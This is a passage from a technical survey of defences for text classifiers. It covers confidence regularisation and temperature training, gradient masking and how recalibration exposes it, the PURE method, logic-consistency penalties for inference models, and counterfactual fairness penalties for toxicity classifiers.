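$$\tfrac12\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|$$

where $T_{ijk}$ limits the second derivatives. The old bound was already valid without this term, so adding it can only loosen the guarantee. The extra penalty might still help as a form of training. For the LSTM, though, they compute it only for the last step in each reading direction, while a certificate would have to cover the whole network.

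Their headline figures are hard to compare with earlier ones. For a CNN on IMDB, they report 79.4% clean accuracy and 80.3% under PWWS. The second figure can exceed the first because they attack only texts that the model first classified correctly. As a share of all texts, it is about 64%. On Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions on ten topics, the same conversion lowers the CNN's figure from 88.6% to about 56%. The earlier penalty scored 66.2% there, in a test that Bouri and Saoud describe as using randomly chosen texts. If that figure is a share of all texts, the new method is less robust than the old one. Its clean accuracy is lower in either case, at 63.3% against 72.8%.

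## Penalties on overconfidence and the false robustness they can produce

TextFooler and similar attacks choose which words to change by measuring shifts in the model's confidence. A model may withstand them because few altered texts would fool it, or because its confidence hardly changes, which leaves the search without guidance. Researchers call the second case gradient masking, after gradient-based attacks on image classifiers. It can make a fragile model look robust, and the risk is greatest with defences that alter the model's confidence directly.

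### Three ways to restrain confidence in training

A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. With two labels, the probability of the higher-scoring label is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap between the logits. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so ordinary training keeps widening the gap even on examples the model already gets right.

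Label smoothing prevents this by changing the target. With $K$ labels and a smoothing coefficient $\alpha$, the target is $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ for the correct label and $\alpha/K$ for each of the others. For two labels and $\alpha = 0.2$, the targets are 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is lowest when the logit gap is 2.2, and it rises if the gap widens further. Adversarial label smoothing is a variant designed to defend against attacks.

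Flooding changes the loss instead. It sets a floor $b$, the flood level, and trains on

$$\tilde{L} = |L-b| + b$$

The flooded loss $\tilde{L}$ equals the ordinary loss $L$ when $L$ is above the flood level. Below that level, any further fall in $L$ raises $\tilde{L}$, so training pushes $L$ back up. A flood level of 0.1 holds the probability of the correct label near 0.90. Flooding-X is a version of flooding for fine-tuning BERT.

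Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, proposed training-time temperature scaling, which divides the logits $l_i$ by a temperature $T$ before computing the probabilities used in training:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}$$

A logit gap of 2.94 gives a confidence of 95% at temperature 1 but only 57% at temperature 10. To reach 95% when training at temperature 10, the model needs a gap of 29.4, so training drives the logits much further apart. Raina and colleagues reasoned that an attacker would then have to move the logits further to change the prediction. But if the model later runs at the usual temperature of 1, a gap of 29.4 makes it almost completely certain.

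Flooding and temperature training, like label smoothing, are general regularisation because they treat every training text the same way and target no particular fault. By contrast, the entropy penalty of Feng and colleagues applied only to reduced inputs.

### The 2025 benchmark

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, a benchmark published at the COLING conference, Wang and Lin (2025) compared seven existing defences with one of their own on six datasets. SST-2 and MR contain single sentences from film reviews, MRPC contains pairs of possible paraphrases, and SciTail contains inference pairs based on science questions. SIQA and CSQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. On the first four datasets, Wang and Lin attacked BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, which are all encoders, networks that turn text into vectors and do not generate text. They ran two attacks on the entire test sets, TextFooler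 and TextBugger, the second of which also misspells words.

Their own method, TTSO++, modifies temperature training, which they call TTSO. It sets a separate temperature for each example:

$$T = T_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, $T_{\text{base}}$ is 10 and $\alpha$, here a scaling factor, is 0.5. The paper describes this rule in two opposite ways, first as lowering the temperature when the model is uncertain and later as raising it. The formula raises it, but only slightly. With two labels, entropy cannot exceed 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35.

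The table gives BERT's accuracy on SST-2. The training times are for RoBERTa on the same dataset, as multiples of ordinary fine-tuning. TAVAT is another method that trains on shifted embeddings.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, % | Under TextFooler, % | Under TextBugger, % | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54 | 6.59 | 28.08 | 1 |
| PGD | 92.64 | 8.73 | 34.27 | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 91.98 | 8.57 | 31.80 | 2.6 |
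| TAVAT | 92.64 | 10.71 | 34.32 | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 89.84 | 11.64 | 30.37 | 1.2 |
| Label smoothing | 91.76 | 12.25 | 39.21 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21 | 15.54 | 39.37 | 1.2 |
| TTSO | 91.71 | 41.63 | 50.85 | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 91.76 | 43.27 | 53.27 | 1.1 |

On these figures, temperature training is several times as robust as adversarial training, takes about a sixth as long as PGD, and does not reduce clean accuracy. The lead was just as large on MRPC, where TTSO++ raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 2.32% to 42.49% and PGD reached 9.86%. It was much smaller on SciTail, where TTSO++ scored 54.47%, TAVAT 52.21% and the undefended model 44.45%. On SIQA, where Wang and Lin tested only RoBERTa, TTSO++ scored 63.01% and TAVAT 62.33%.

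Flooding-X did worst overall. It helped BERT on SST-2 but lowered accuracy under TextFooler for the other three encoders. Wang and Lin blame its "non-targeted regularisation", which treats all examples alike. Label smoothing and TTSO do the same, so that can't be the whole explanation.

The benchmark used weaker adversarial training than was available. Wang and Lin left out FreeLB++, which had the best results in the 2021 comparison by Li and colleagues, and ran PGD and FreeLB with five search steps, although FreeLB++ had been most robust with 30. They also left out generative language models, saying that these classify ordinary texts less accurately. Llama 3 8B scored 89.46% on SST-2 with no examples in its prompt, slightly below BERT, but the same comparison lists GPT-3.5 at 98% with five examples.

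### How sharper probabilities defeat an attack

Raina and colleagues had shown a year earlier that a model can gain this much apparent robustness without further training. They took a normally trained DeBERTa model and divided its logits by a temperature far below 1 at test time, which sharpens the probabilities without changing the predicted label. Accuracy on MR nevertheless rose from 17.82% to 54.35% under TextFooler and from 20.11% to 65.60% under DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. Every text that fooled the original model would still have fooled the sharpened one, but the attacks no longer found most of these texts.

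Suppose a review starts with a logit gap of 3.5 in favour of the correct label, about the average confidence of the original model, and an attacker makes one substitution after another.

| Logit gap | Confidence in the correct label at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.97 | 1.000000000 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.999999998 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.007 |

The prediction flips at the same point in both columns. At temperature 1, each substitution visibly lowers the confidence, so TextFooler can distinguish useful substitutions from useless ones. For example, when the gap falls from 2 to 1, confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73. At temperature 0.1, the same substitution lowers confidence by less than 0.0001.

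In exact arithmetic, an attacker could still rank the substitutions, because with two labels a smaller gap always means lower confidence. But computers usually store these numbers to about seven digits, so any confidence above roughly 0.99999997 is rounded to exactly 1. At temperature 0.1, gaps of 3.5 and 2 therefore both give a confidence of 1, and the first substitution seems to have no effect. Raina and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.29 between TextFooler's rankings of the words in each review for the original and sharpened models. On a two-label task, rounding is probably the cause, since sharpening alone would preserve the order.

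Very low confidence can also interfere with an attack. When Raina and colleagues flattened the probabilities until the model was about 50.00007% confident in each prediction, accuracy under DeepWordBug rose to 32.18%. Accuracy under TextFooler changed little, at 20.98%.

Developers can create the same illusion by accident, because some adversarial training procedures include gradient normalisation, which rescales every training update to the same size. Raina and colleagues found that it raised DeBERTa's average confidence from 97.08% to 99.96%, presumably because the updates stay large after the loss has almost vanished. Under TextFooler, an otherwise ordinary model trained with gradient normalisation scored 47.22%, and one trained with both gradient normalisation and PGD scored 58.02%. A developer could easily have credited the second score to PGD.

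### Recalibrating the model before attacking it

An attacker who can see the logits can undo the sharpening:

1. Collect some ordinary labelled texts and find the temperature at which the model's probabilities fit their labels best, as measured by cross-entropy.
2. Divide the model's logits by that temperature to make a recalibrated copy.
3. Attack the copy, whose confidence now responds to each substitution.
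4. Give the resulting texts to the original model.

The last step works because dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so a text that fools the copy also fools the original. The defender cannot prevent this by choosing a different temperature at test time.

Recalibration worked well on overconfident models but failed on the flattened one, where the fitting procedure did not find a suitable temperature. For such cases, Raina and colleagues searched directly for the temperature at which an attack does the most damage. This lowered the flattened model's accuracy under DeepWordBug from 32.18% to 21.98%. The search takes much longer because each temperature tried requires a new round of attacks.

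Testing an overconfident model on texts that fooled another model is a poor substitute for recalibrating it and attacking it directly. Raina and colleagues attacked a standard model with TextFooler, then tested an overconfident, adversarially trained model on the resulting texts. It classified 52.47% of them correctly, but its accuracy was 18.36% when they recalibrated it and attacked it directly.

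### How much robustness survives

The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on MR under TextFooler, with and without recalibration.

| Training, in % | Ordinary attack | Attack after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.82 | 17.80 |
| Standard, sharpened at test time | 54.35 | 17.82 |
| Standard, with gradient normalisation | 47.22 | 18.79 |
| PGD | 19.92 | 19.90 |
| PGD, with gradient normalisation | 58.02 | 17.73 |
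| ASCC | 15.13 | 15.10 |
| ASCC, with gradient normalisation | 54.32 | 15.13 |
| Temperature 200, with gradient normalisation | 56.62 | 26.83 |

For adversarial training, the result depends entirely on gradient normalisation. PGD's apparent 40-point gain with normalisation disappeared after recalibration. Its gain without normalisation was genuine but only two points, so the embedding-shift methods were not masking anything by themselves.

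After recalibration, the accuracy of the temperature-trained model fell from 56.62% to 26.83%, which was still eight points above the recalibrated model with standard training. About a fifth of the apparent improvement was real, though this estimate is rough because the standard deviation across three runs was 4.57 points. Clean accuracy fell by one point, from 88.56% to 87.55%. Gradient normalisation did not cause the real gain, since a model trained at the same temperature without it scored 26.85% after recalibration. Adding PGD to temperature training did not help either, as the combined model scored 24.55%.

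The benefit varied with the dataset and the temperature. After recalibration, a temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler on MRPC from 38.83% to 43.92%, but a temperature of 50 lowered it to 31.88%. On a dataset of tweets labelled by emotion, a temperature of 20 made no difference, and a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under attack by five points but lowered clean accuracy by seven. On AG News, a temperature of 20 reduced accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%. When Raina and colleagues trained on only about a tenth of the AG News data, the same temperature raised it from 32.33% to 38.33%. They could not explain the difference.

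### What this means for the benchmark's ranking

Wang and Lin cite this work and describe the illusion of robustness, but they attacked every model with the default settings of a standard software library and report no recalibration. They attribute TTSO's success to better calibration, although training at a high temperature tends to make a model overconfident when the temperature is set back to 1. Their scores for TTSO and TTSO++ are therefore upper limits on robustness, and probably far too high.

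Both papers report TextFooler attacks on BERT trained on MR at a temperature of 10, which allows a rough comparison. Wang and Lin measured a 31-point rise, from 3.94% to 35.27%. Raina and colleagues, who recalibrated, measured a five-point rise, from 21.01% to 25.88%. The undefended models already differ by 17 points, so the training or the attacks must also have differed in other ways, and recalibration may not explain the whole discrepancy.

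The number of times an attack runs the model also suggests masking. TextBugger ran the undefended BERT model an average of 41 times per SST-2 sentence, compared with 45 times with label smoothing and 96 with TTSO. Wang and Lin count a higher number as a sign of robustness, but a search also takes longer when the confidence scores give it no guidance.

The scores for PGD and FreeLB are probably about right, provided that Wang and Lin did not use gradient normalisation. Label smoothing also leaves less room for masking, because even the largest coefficient they tried, 0.5, sets a target confidence of 75% on a two-label task, and at that level each substitution still visibly changes the model's confidence. But neither paper tested label smoothing with recalibration. In a fair test, temperature training might still come first on film reviews, with a lead of a few points instead of thirty, but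 it could come last on a dataset like AG News.

TTSO++'s advantage over TTSO is even less certain. For BERT on SST-2, it was less than two points, and Wang and Lin don't report how much results varied across repeated runs. The temperatures used by the two methods differed by at most 3.5%. If training at a temperature of 10.35 instead of 10 did help, a better fixed temperature would probably help as much.

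### Whether regularisation is the more general defence

Researchers disagree about how regularisation compares with adversarial training. Wang and Lin call regularisation more flexible and generalisable because it needs no list of synonyms and suits any task. They say that training on embedding shifts often overfits to particular attack patterns. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) says that regularisation needs little computation but tends to bring limited gains in robustness. Yang Wang and Chenghua Lin co-wrote both papers. The second cites the first but compares only two regularisation methods, Flooding-X and adversarial label smoothing, and omits TTSO, which had done far better than either.

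*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* argues that existing defences typically protect against changes at only one level, whether characters, words or whole sentences, and may fail badly against changes at another. This criticism applies to adversarial training as much as to regularisation.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "general". A method that needs no synonym list is easy to apply to a new task, but it isn't necessarily effective against new attacks. The results for effectiveness are mixed. In tests by Wang and colleagues, adversarial label smoothing beat PGD under TextFooler on the two film-review datasets, SST-2 and MR, but PGD did better on the other four. On SICK, a set of inference pairs, PGD scored 37.18% and label smoothing 29.17%.

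Small differences between these methods also fail to replicate. For BERT on SST-2, Flooding-X scored 11.64% under TextFooler in the benchmark and 4.12% in the later paper. The undefended model scored between 6% and 7% in both, so Flooding-X appears to improve robustness in the benchmark and reduce it in the later paper.

Raina and colleagues provide better evidence, because they recalibrated their models and used four attacks. They compared temperature training with training on texts that one of these attacks, DeepWordBug, had altered. The other three attacks swap words.

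| DeBERTa on MR, accuracy after recalibration, % | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.11 | 18.79 | 21.36 | 32.40 |
| DeepWordBug texts | 37.43 | 22.36 | 26.11 | 34.74 |
| Temperature 200 | 35.18 | 26.83 | 31.49 | 35.83 |
| Both | 36.40 | 26.92 | 31.43 | 36.99 |

Training on the altered texts protected best against the attack that produced them, but temperature training did better against the other three, so regularisation was the more general defence on this dataset. This might not hold on AG News, where temperature training reduced robustness to all four attacks.

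### Removing the dominant direction

Wang and colleagues' own defence, PURE, changes the network and leaves the loss alone. An encoder's last layer produces one vector for each token in a text. These vectors often have a large component in common, which the authors associate with frequent words such as "the", and they suggest that it gives attackers a predictable direction to exploit. PURE finds the direction $v_1$ in which the vectors are largest overall, known as the first principal component, and removes it from all of them:

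$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

Each row of $X$ is the vector of one token. If a text has two tokens with vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1), the dominant direction is (1, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which preserves the difference between the tokens without the part they share. PURE then combines the vectors with a form of attention that has no trainable parameters, and the whole network goes through ordinary fine-tuning.

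On SST-2, PURE raised BERT's accuracy from 6.32% to 30.37% under the TextFooler attack and from 13.78% to 36.02% under PWWS, while clean accuracy fell from 92.09% to 90.88%. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on up to four attacked versions of each training sentence, but the benefit levelled off well short of PURE's. On MRPC, training took 1.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning with PURE and 3.3 times as long with PGD.

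Removing the dominant direction contributes less to this result than the paper's title suggests. Alone, it raised accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 only to 10.27%, while the attention step alone raised it to 16.09%. The two work much better together, but part of the combined effect depends on randomness. PURE saves time by estimating the dominant direction from random projections. When Wang and colleagues computed it exactly, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.37% to 24.49% on SST-2 and from 17.22% to 3.86% on MRPC, where the undefended model scored 2.32%.

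Wang and colleagues suggest that the random step acts as regularisation and that its unpredictability makes effective attacks harder to craft. The second effect would be another form of masking, because if the model's confidence varies slightly each time it processes the same text, an attacker may mistake that variation for the effect of a substitution. Recalibration would not remove this noise, but averaging several runs for each candidate text would reduce it. The main experiments include neither recalibration nor averaging. The random step may also improve training, since clean accuracy on MRPC was 82.20% with it and 75.77% without.

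PURE helped much less with Qwen2.5, a small generative model. Removing one direction raised the model's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 5.66% to 9.06%. Removing three raised it to 13.18% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues think that larger generative models spread the effects of an attack over more directions, but they did not test any model with more than a billion parameters.

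## Penalties that enforce a stated rule on logic or identity terms

A designer can penalise a model for breaking a stated rule about how its outputs on two or more inputs should relate, instead of restraining its confidence in general. Researchers have done this mainly for logical relations between sentences and for words that name social groups.

### How a logical rule becomes a loss

Besides the rule that contradiction runs both ways, Minervini and Riedel wrote four others for natural language inference. The first is that every sentence entails itself. The next two are that if one sentence entails another, or is neutral towards it, the second does not contradict the first. The last is that entailment carries through a chain. "The girl plays with a red ball" entails "The girl plays with a ball", which entails "The girl plays", so the first sentence must also entail the third.

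Their penalty for contradiction extends to any rule of the form "if the body holds, the head holds":

$$R = \max\big(0,\; p(\text{body}) - p(\text{head})\big)$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that sentence $a$ contradicts sentence $b$, but only 0.4 that $b$ contradicts $a$. The penalty is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Training can remove it by lowering the 0.9 or raising the 0.4, and the penalty pushes equally on both because it contains no information about which one is wrong. If the body has two conditions, as in the rule about chains, its probability is the smaller of the two. If the model gives the first two entailments probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the third 0.3, the penalty is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

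To find sentences that break a rule, the search changes a word, deletes a phrase or inserts a phrase from another sentence. For the pair "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed" and "a man is pushing something", changing "pushing" to "carrying" in the second sentence raised the penalty from 0.01 to 0.92.

Other papers turn a rule into a loss differently. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) penalises the difference between the logarithms of the two contradiction probabilities. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) treats each statement as independently true with the probability the model assigns it, and uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds as the loss. The table applies all three losses to the rule "if $a$ contradicts $b$, then $b$ contradicts $a$".

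| Contradiction probability, $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $a$ | Difference | Difference of logarithms | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 0.09 and 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

The logarithmic penalty depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so for a given ratio it is just as large when the model considers a contradiction unlikely in both orders as when it considers one likely. The semantic loss also discourages uncertainty, because it is positive even when the two probabilities agree. If both are 0.5, for example, independent draws would break the rule a quarter of the time.

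### Violations and accuracy

Minervini and Riedel tested two LSTM-based networks, ESIM and cBiLSTM, and the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), which Welbl and colleagues later used for their deletion experiments. Before regularisation, all three models often broke the rules on SNLI's training pairs. The percentages are out of the cases in which the body of the rule held.

| Rule, violations in % | cBiLSTM | DAM | ESIM |
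|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence entails itself | 23.76 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Contradiction runs both ways | 46.17 | 16.70 | 9.84 |
| Entailment excludes contradiction in the other order | 12.29 | 5.92 | 3.23 |
| Neutrality excludes contradiction in the other order | 18.91 | 16.32 | 10.08 |

They then fine-tuned each model for ten more passes through the data with the penalty and the search, and report that violations fell drastically. To measure accuracy on difficult cases, they picked the 100 SNLI test pairs on which a given model broke the rules most, added a copy of each pair with its two sentences swapped, and labelled the swapped pairs by hand.

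| Accuracy before → after, in % | SNLI test set | Pairs chosen with DAM | Pairs chosen with ESIM | Pairs chosen with cBiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 86.3 → 86.4 | 47.4 → 83.3 | 55.7 → 71.4 | 81.5 → 93.0 |
| ESIM | 87.3 → 87.6 | 72.4 → 89.1 | 52.1 → 78.1 | 87.0 → 96.5 |
| cBiLSTM | 81.0 → 81.1 | 56.3 → 85.4 | 47.9 → 74.0 | 51.5 → 92.5 |

The largest gains are partly due to selection, since a model is bound to do badly on pairs picked for its own failures. On pairs picked with a different model, the gains still range from 9.5 to 29.2 points. However, Minervini and Riedel picked the pairs using the models before regularisation. As with old TextFooler attacks, a new search on the regularised models might find violations that these pairs miss.

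Clean accuracy on SNLI rose by at most 0.3 points. Li and colleagues gained 0.2 points on SNLI just by fine-tuning BERT a second time, so extra training could explain an improvement that small.

### The same rules without a search

Li and colleagues reversed labelled SNLI and MNLI pairs. They also added 100,000 unlabelled pairs and 100,000 unlabelled triples of image captions, drawn at random from the same topic rather than by searching for violations. In the first pass through the data, the symmetry penalty was positive on at least 97% of the pairs, because the two probabilities are almost never exactly equal. The penalty for the chain rules was positive on only 7–12% of the triples, because the rules' conditions seldom hold for random sentences. A search may therefore be more useful for rules with several conditions.

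When BERT predicted a contradiction in at least one order, it failed to predict one in the other order about 60% of the time. Training with the penalties left accuracy within 0.2 points of a model that had been fine-tuned twice without them. Li and colleagues say that the penalties can "almost annihilate" inconsistencies, but their own counts give a more mixed picture:

| Predictions on 100,000 pairs of captions | BERT | BERT with penalties |
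|---|---|---|
| Contradiction in both orders | 10,712 | 4,025 |
| Contradiction in one order only | 16,091 | 1,302 |
| Neutral in both orders | 39,231 | 73,425 |
| Violations, as a share of all pairs | 16.1% | 1.3% |
| Violations, as a share of pairs with any contradiction | 60.0% | 24.4% |

Much of the improvement came from the model predicting contradiction less often. Under one rule, if a sentence entails a second sentence that contradicts a third, the first must also contradict the third. Violations of this rule fell from 1.8% to 0.2% of all triples, but only from 49.6% to 46.5% of the triples to which it applied. The extra neutral predictions may well be correct, because two random captions on one topic are usually unrelated, but consistency alone doesn't show that they are. Li and colleagues found that without any labelled data, the penalties can make every prediction neutral, which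 breaks none of the rules.

Neither paper tests the same penalty with and without a search, or compares it with adversarial training on labelled sentences, so the value of Minervini and Riedel's search remains unknown.

Later work applied such rules to generative models. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned a question-answering model with the semantic loss. With only 5–10% of the facts for training, this made the model more consistent and more accurate on facts implied by the training set than ordinary fine-tuning did. With 75% of the facts, ordinary fine-tuning matched it on the implied facts, because the model could learn many of them directly.

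Larger models still break logical rules. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that language models judged about a tenth of contradictions between mathematical statements differently when the order of the statements changed. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across logical rewrites, such as double negations, for only 60.3%. Turning on reasoning raised this consistency to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 was consistent for 86.6% with or without reasoning.

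### Pairing the outputs for different identity terms

A toxicity classifier estimates whether a comment is rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. Words such as "gay" occur often in abusive comments, so a classifier may learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) trained a CNN on Wikipedia comments. It rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

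Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, replaces the identity terms in each training comment $x$ with random others to get $x'$, and minimises

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\big|g(x) - g(x')\big|$$

where $g$ is the model's logit for toxicity. A probability of 98% corresponds to a logit of 3.9 and 2% to −3.9, so this pair has a penalty of 7.8 when $\lambda$ is 1. The swap is random, with no search.

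Garg and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same special token, and augmentation adds comments with swapped terms and keeps their original labels. The researchers used 35 terms in training and held out others for testing. The first two columns show the average change in the predicted probability when one term replaces another in a non-toxic comment. The last two show how much the share of correctly classified comments differs between groups.

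| Training | Change, training terms | Change, held-out terms | Group difference, non-toxic comments | Group difference, toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
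| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Augmentation barely reduced the effect of a swap, perhaps because the task loss rewards a correct label for each comment and doesn't compare the two outputs. Logit pairing almost removed the effect for the training terms. For held-out terms, even the strongest penalty reduced it by only about a sixth.

All the methods ranked toxic comments above non-toxic ones about equally well. Their area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random non-toxic one, was 0.962–0.964. But a model can give two sentences the same score and be wrong about both. The blind model rated "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both 61% likely to be toxic, whereas logit pairing with λ = 5 rated both at 14%.

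### Limiting the credit that a term receives

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, penalised the model's use of a term within a single comment. They measured this with Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that divides the prediction among the input words. It moves in a straight line from an uninformative input $x'$ to the real one, $x$, and averages the slope of the output $f$ along the way:

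$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

If a model takes a single input $x$ and outputs $x^2$, its average slope between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.6$ is 0.6. The attribution is this slope times the change in input, $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, which equals the change in output. With several inputs, the attributions add up to the total change in output. A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions for each number in its embedding.

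The penalty is $\lambda\sum_i a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is the attribution of the $i$-th identity term in the comment. Liu and Avci tried values of $\lambda$ up to 10<sup>8</sup> and chose 10<sup>6</sup>. At that weight, an attribution of 0.001 adds 1 to the loss, as much as giving the correct label a probability of 37%. The average attribution of "gay" fell from 0.272 to 0.000. The toxicity score of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, while that of "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144.

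They compared the penalty with two other methods, replacing the identity terms with a single token and giving comments that contain those terms ten times the usual weight. The last two columns show results on template sentences such as "Being [identity] is wonderful". Disparity is the sum, over all terms, of the absolute difference between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate.

| Training | Accuracy, Wikipedia, % | F1, Wikipedia, % | AUC, templates | Disparity in false alarms |
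|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5 | 72.8 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Extra weight | 95.7 | 73.9 | 0.850 | 2.90 |
| Hidden terms | 93.9 | 60.7 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 95.8 | 75.2 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the disparity without reducing accuracy, but training took 30 minutes instead of one. A coarser estimate of the attributions cut this to six minutes. Hiding the terms removed the disparity completely but reduced AUC on Wikipedia comments from 0.948 to 0.904. Garg and colleagues found no such loss with the same method and a similar network, so it is uncertain how much hiding terms reduces performance.

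Extra weight also failed in Surana (2026), *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, which gave more weight either to rare groups or to whichever group had the highest loss. With standard training, the error rate was 19.9 points higher on comments mentioning white people than on comments mentioning no group. This gap grew to 21.7 points with the first weighting and 20.5 with the second. With both weightings, the model was also more than 99% certain that some harmless comments about white people, Muslims, or gay people were toxic, an error the standard model never made.

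### A direct comparison with adversarial training

A direct comparison exists for identity terms, but not for logical rules. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, trained small networks on top of fixed BERT features with three methods. SenSR is adversarial training, which searches for a damaging shift of the features and trains on the task loss there. SenSeI runs a similar search but penalises the change in output. Both searches can move freely in the directions in which features change when an identity term is swapped, but are penalised for moving in other directions. The third method is logit pairing with random swaps.

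The first three result columns cover toxic comment detection. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments, and consistency is the share of comments whose label stays the same under all 50 swaps. In the last column, the model predicts a person's occupation from a biography, with male and female pronouns exchanged.

| Training | Balanced accuracy, % | Change in output under swaps | Consistency, % | Consistency, biographies, % |
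|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.7 | 0.072 | 62.1 | 94.2 |
| SenSR (search, task loss) | 79.4 | 0.043 | 72.9 | 97.6 |
| Logit pairing (random, output penalty) | 79.5 | 0.032 | 76.3 | 97.4 |
| SenSeI (search, output penalty) | 79.1 | 0.029 | 77.3 | 97.7 |

On toxic comments, replacing the task loss with an output penalty helped more than replacing random swaps with a search. The one-point difference in consistency between SenSeI and logit pairing is well within the standard deviation across ten runs, which was over four points. On biographies, the three methods were almost equal, and none reduced accuracy noticeably.

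Altinisik and colleagues found the opposite for synonyms, where the task loss protected BERT better than an output penalty. But the two comparisons used different measures. Altinisik and colleagues counted successful attacks, so a model had to keep the correct label to do well. Yurochkin and Sun measured how much the output changes, which their penalty directly reduces. They point out that a model with a constant output would satisfy their fairness condition perfectly.

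### Swaps that change the meaning

All these penalties assume that the identity term should make no difference, but sometimes it should. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues found 83 toxic comments that the standard model caught and the model with λ = 5 missed, and only 20 that the penalised model caught and the standard model missed. In 27 of the 83, one of the authors judged that swapping the identity term changed whether the comment was toxic.

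They tried to avoid this problem by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where such cases are rarer, but this made little difference. The effect of a swap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because training had made the embeddings of the identity terms nearly identical and the model uses the same embeddings for every comment. Liu and Avci similarly acknowledge that their model ignores an identity term even when someone uses it as an insult. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) also found that training on swapped terms made models fairer on non-toxic texts but worse on toxic ones.

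Automatic swaps can also produce nonsense, such as "black house" from "white house". In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) generated sentence pairs with word lists, a style-transfer model and GPT-3, then asked crowdworkers whether a classifier should treat the two sentences alike. The crowdworkers agreed that it should for more than 75% of the pairs. Dorner and colleagues trained a second classifier on these judgements to filter the remaining pairs, and used the filtered pairs for logit pairing. Human judgement replaces part of the written rule in this method, although people may disagree about what fair treatment requires.

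When an edit changes the correct answer, the rule should instead require the model's output to change. *PACT* (2026) pairs two inputs that differ in one decisive fact and penalises the model if its relative preference between the two answers doesn't shift far enough. If the model gives the first answer a 51% probability before the edit and 49% after it, both predictions are right, but the preference has barely moved, so the penalty remains. A general bias towards one answer cannot reduce the penalty, because it affects both inputs equally and cancels out.

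### Choosing the weight

The weight a penalty needs depends on the penalty's units. Liu and Avci needed a weight of 10<sup>6</sup>. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tried weights from 0.01 to 100 for most attribution methods, but at most 0.01 for occlusion, which measures a word's importance by removing it. They chose the weight using a combination of accuracy and fairness on validation data. An earlier study that tuned for accuracy alone found attribution penalties less successful, and Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this difference in tuning.

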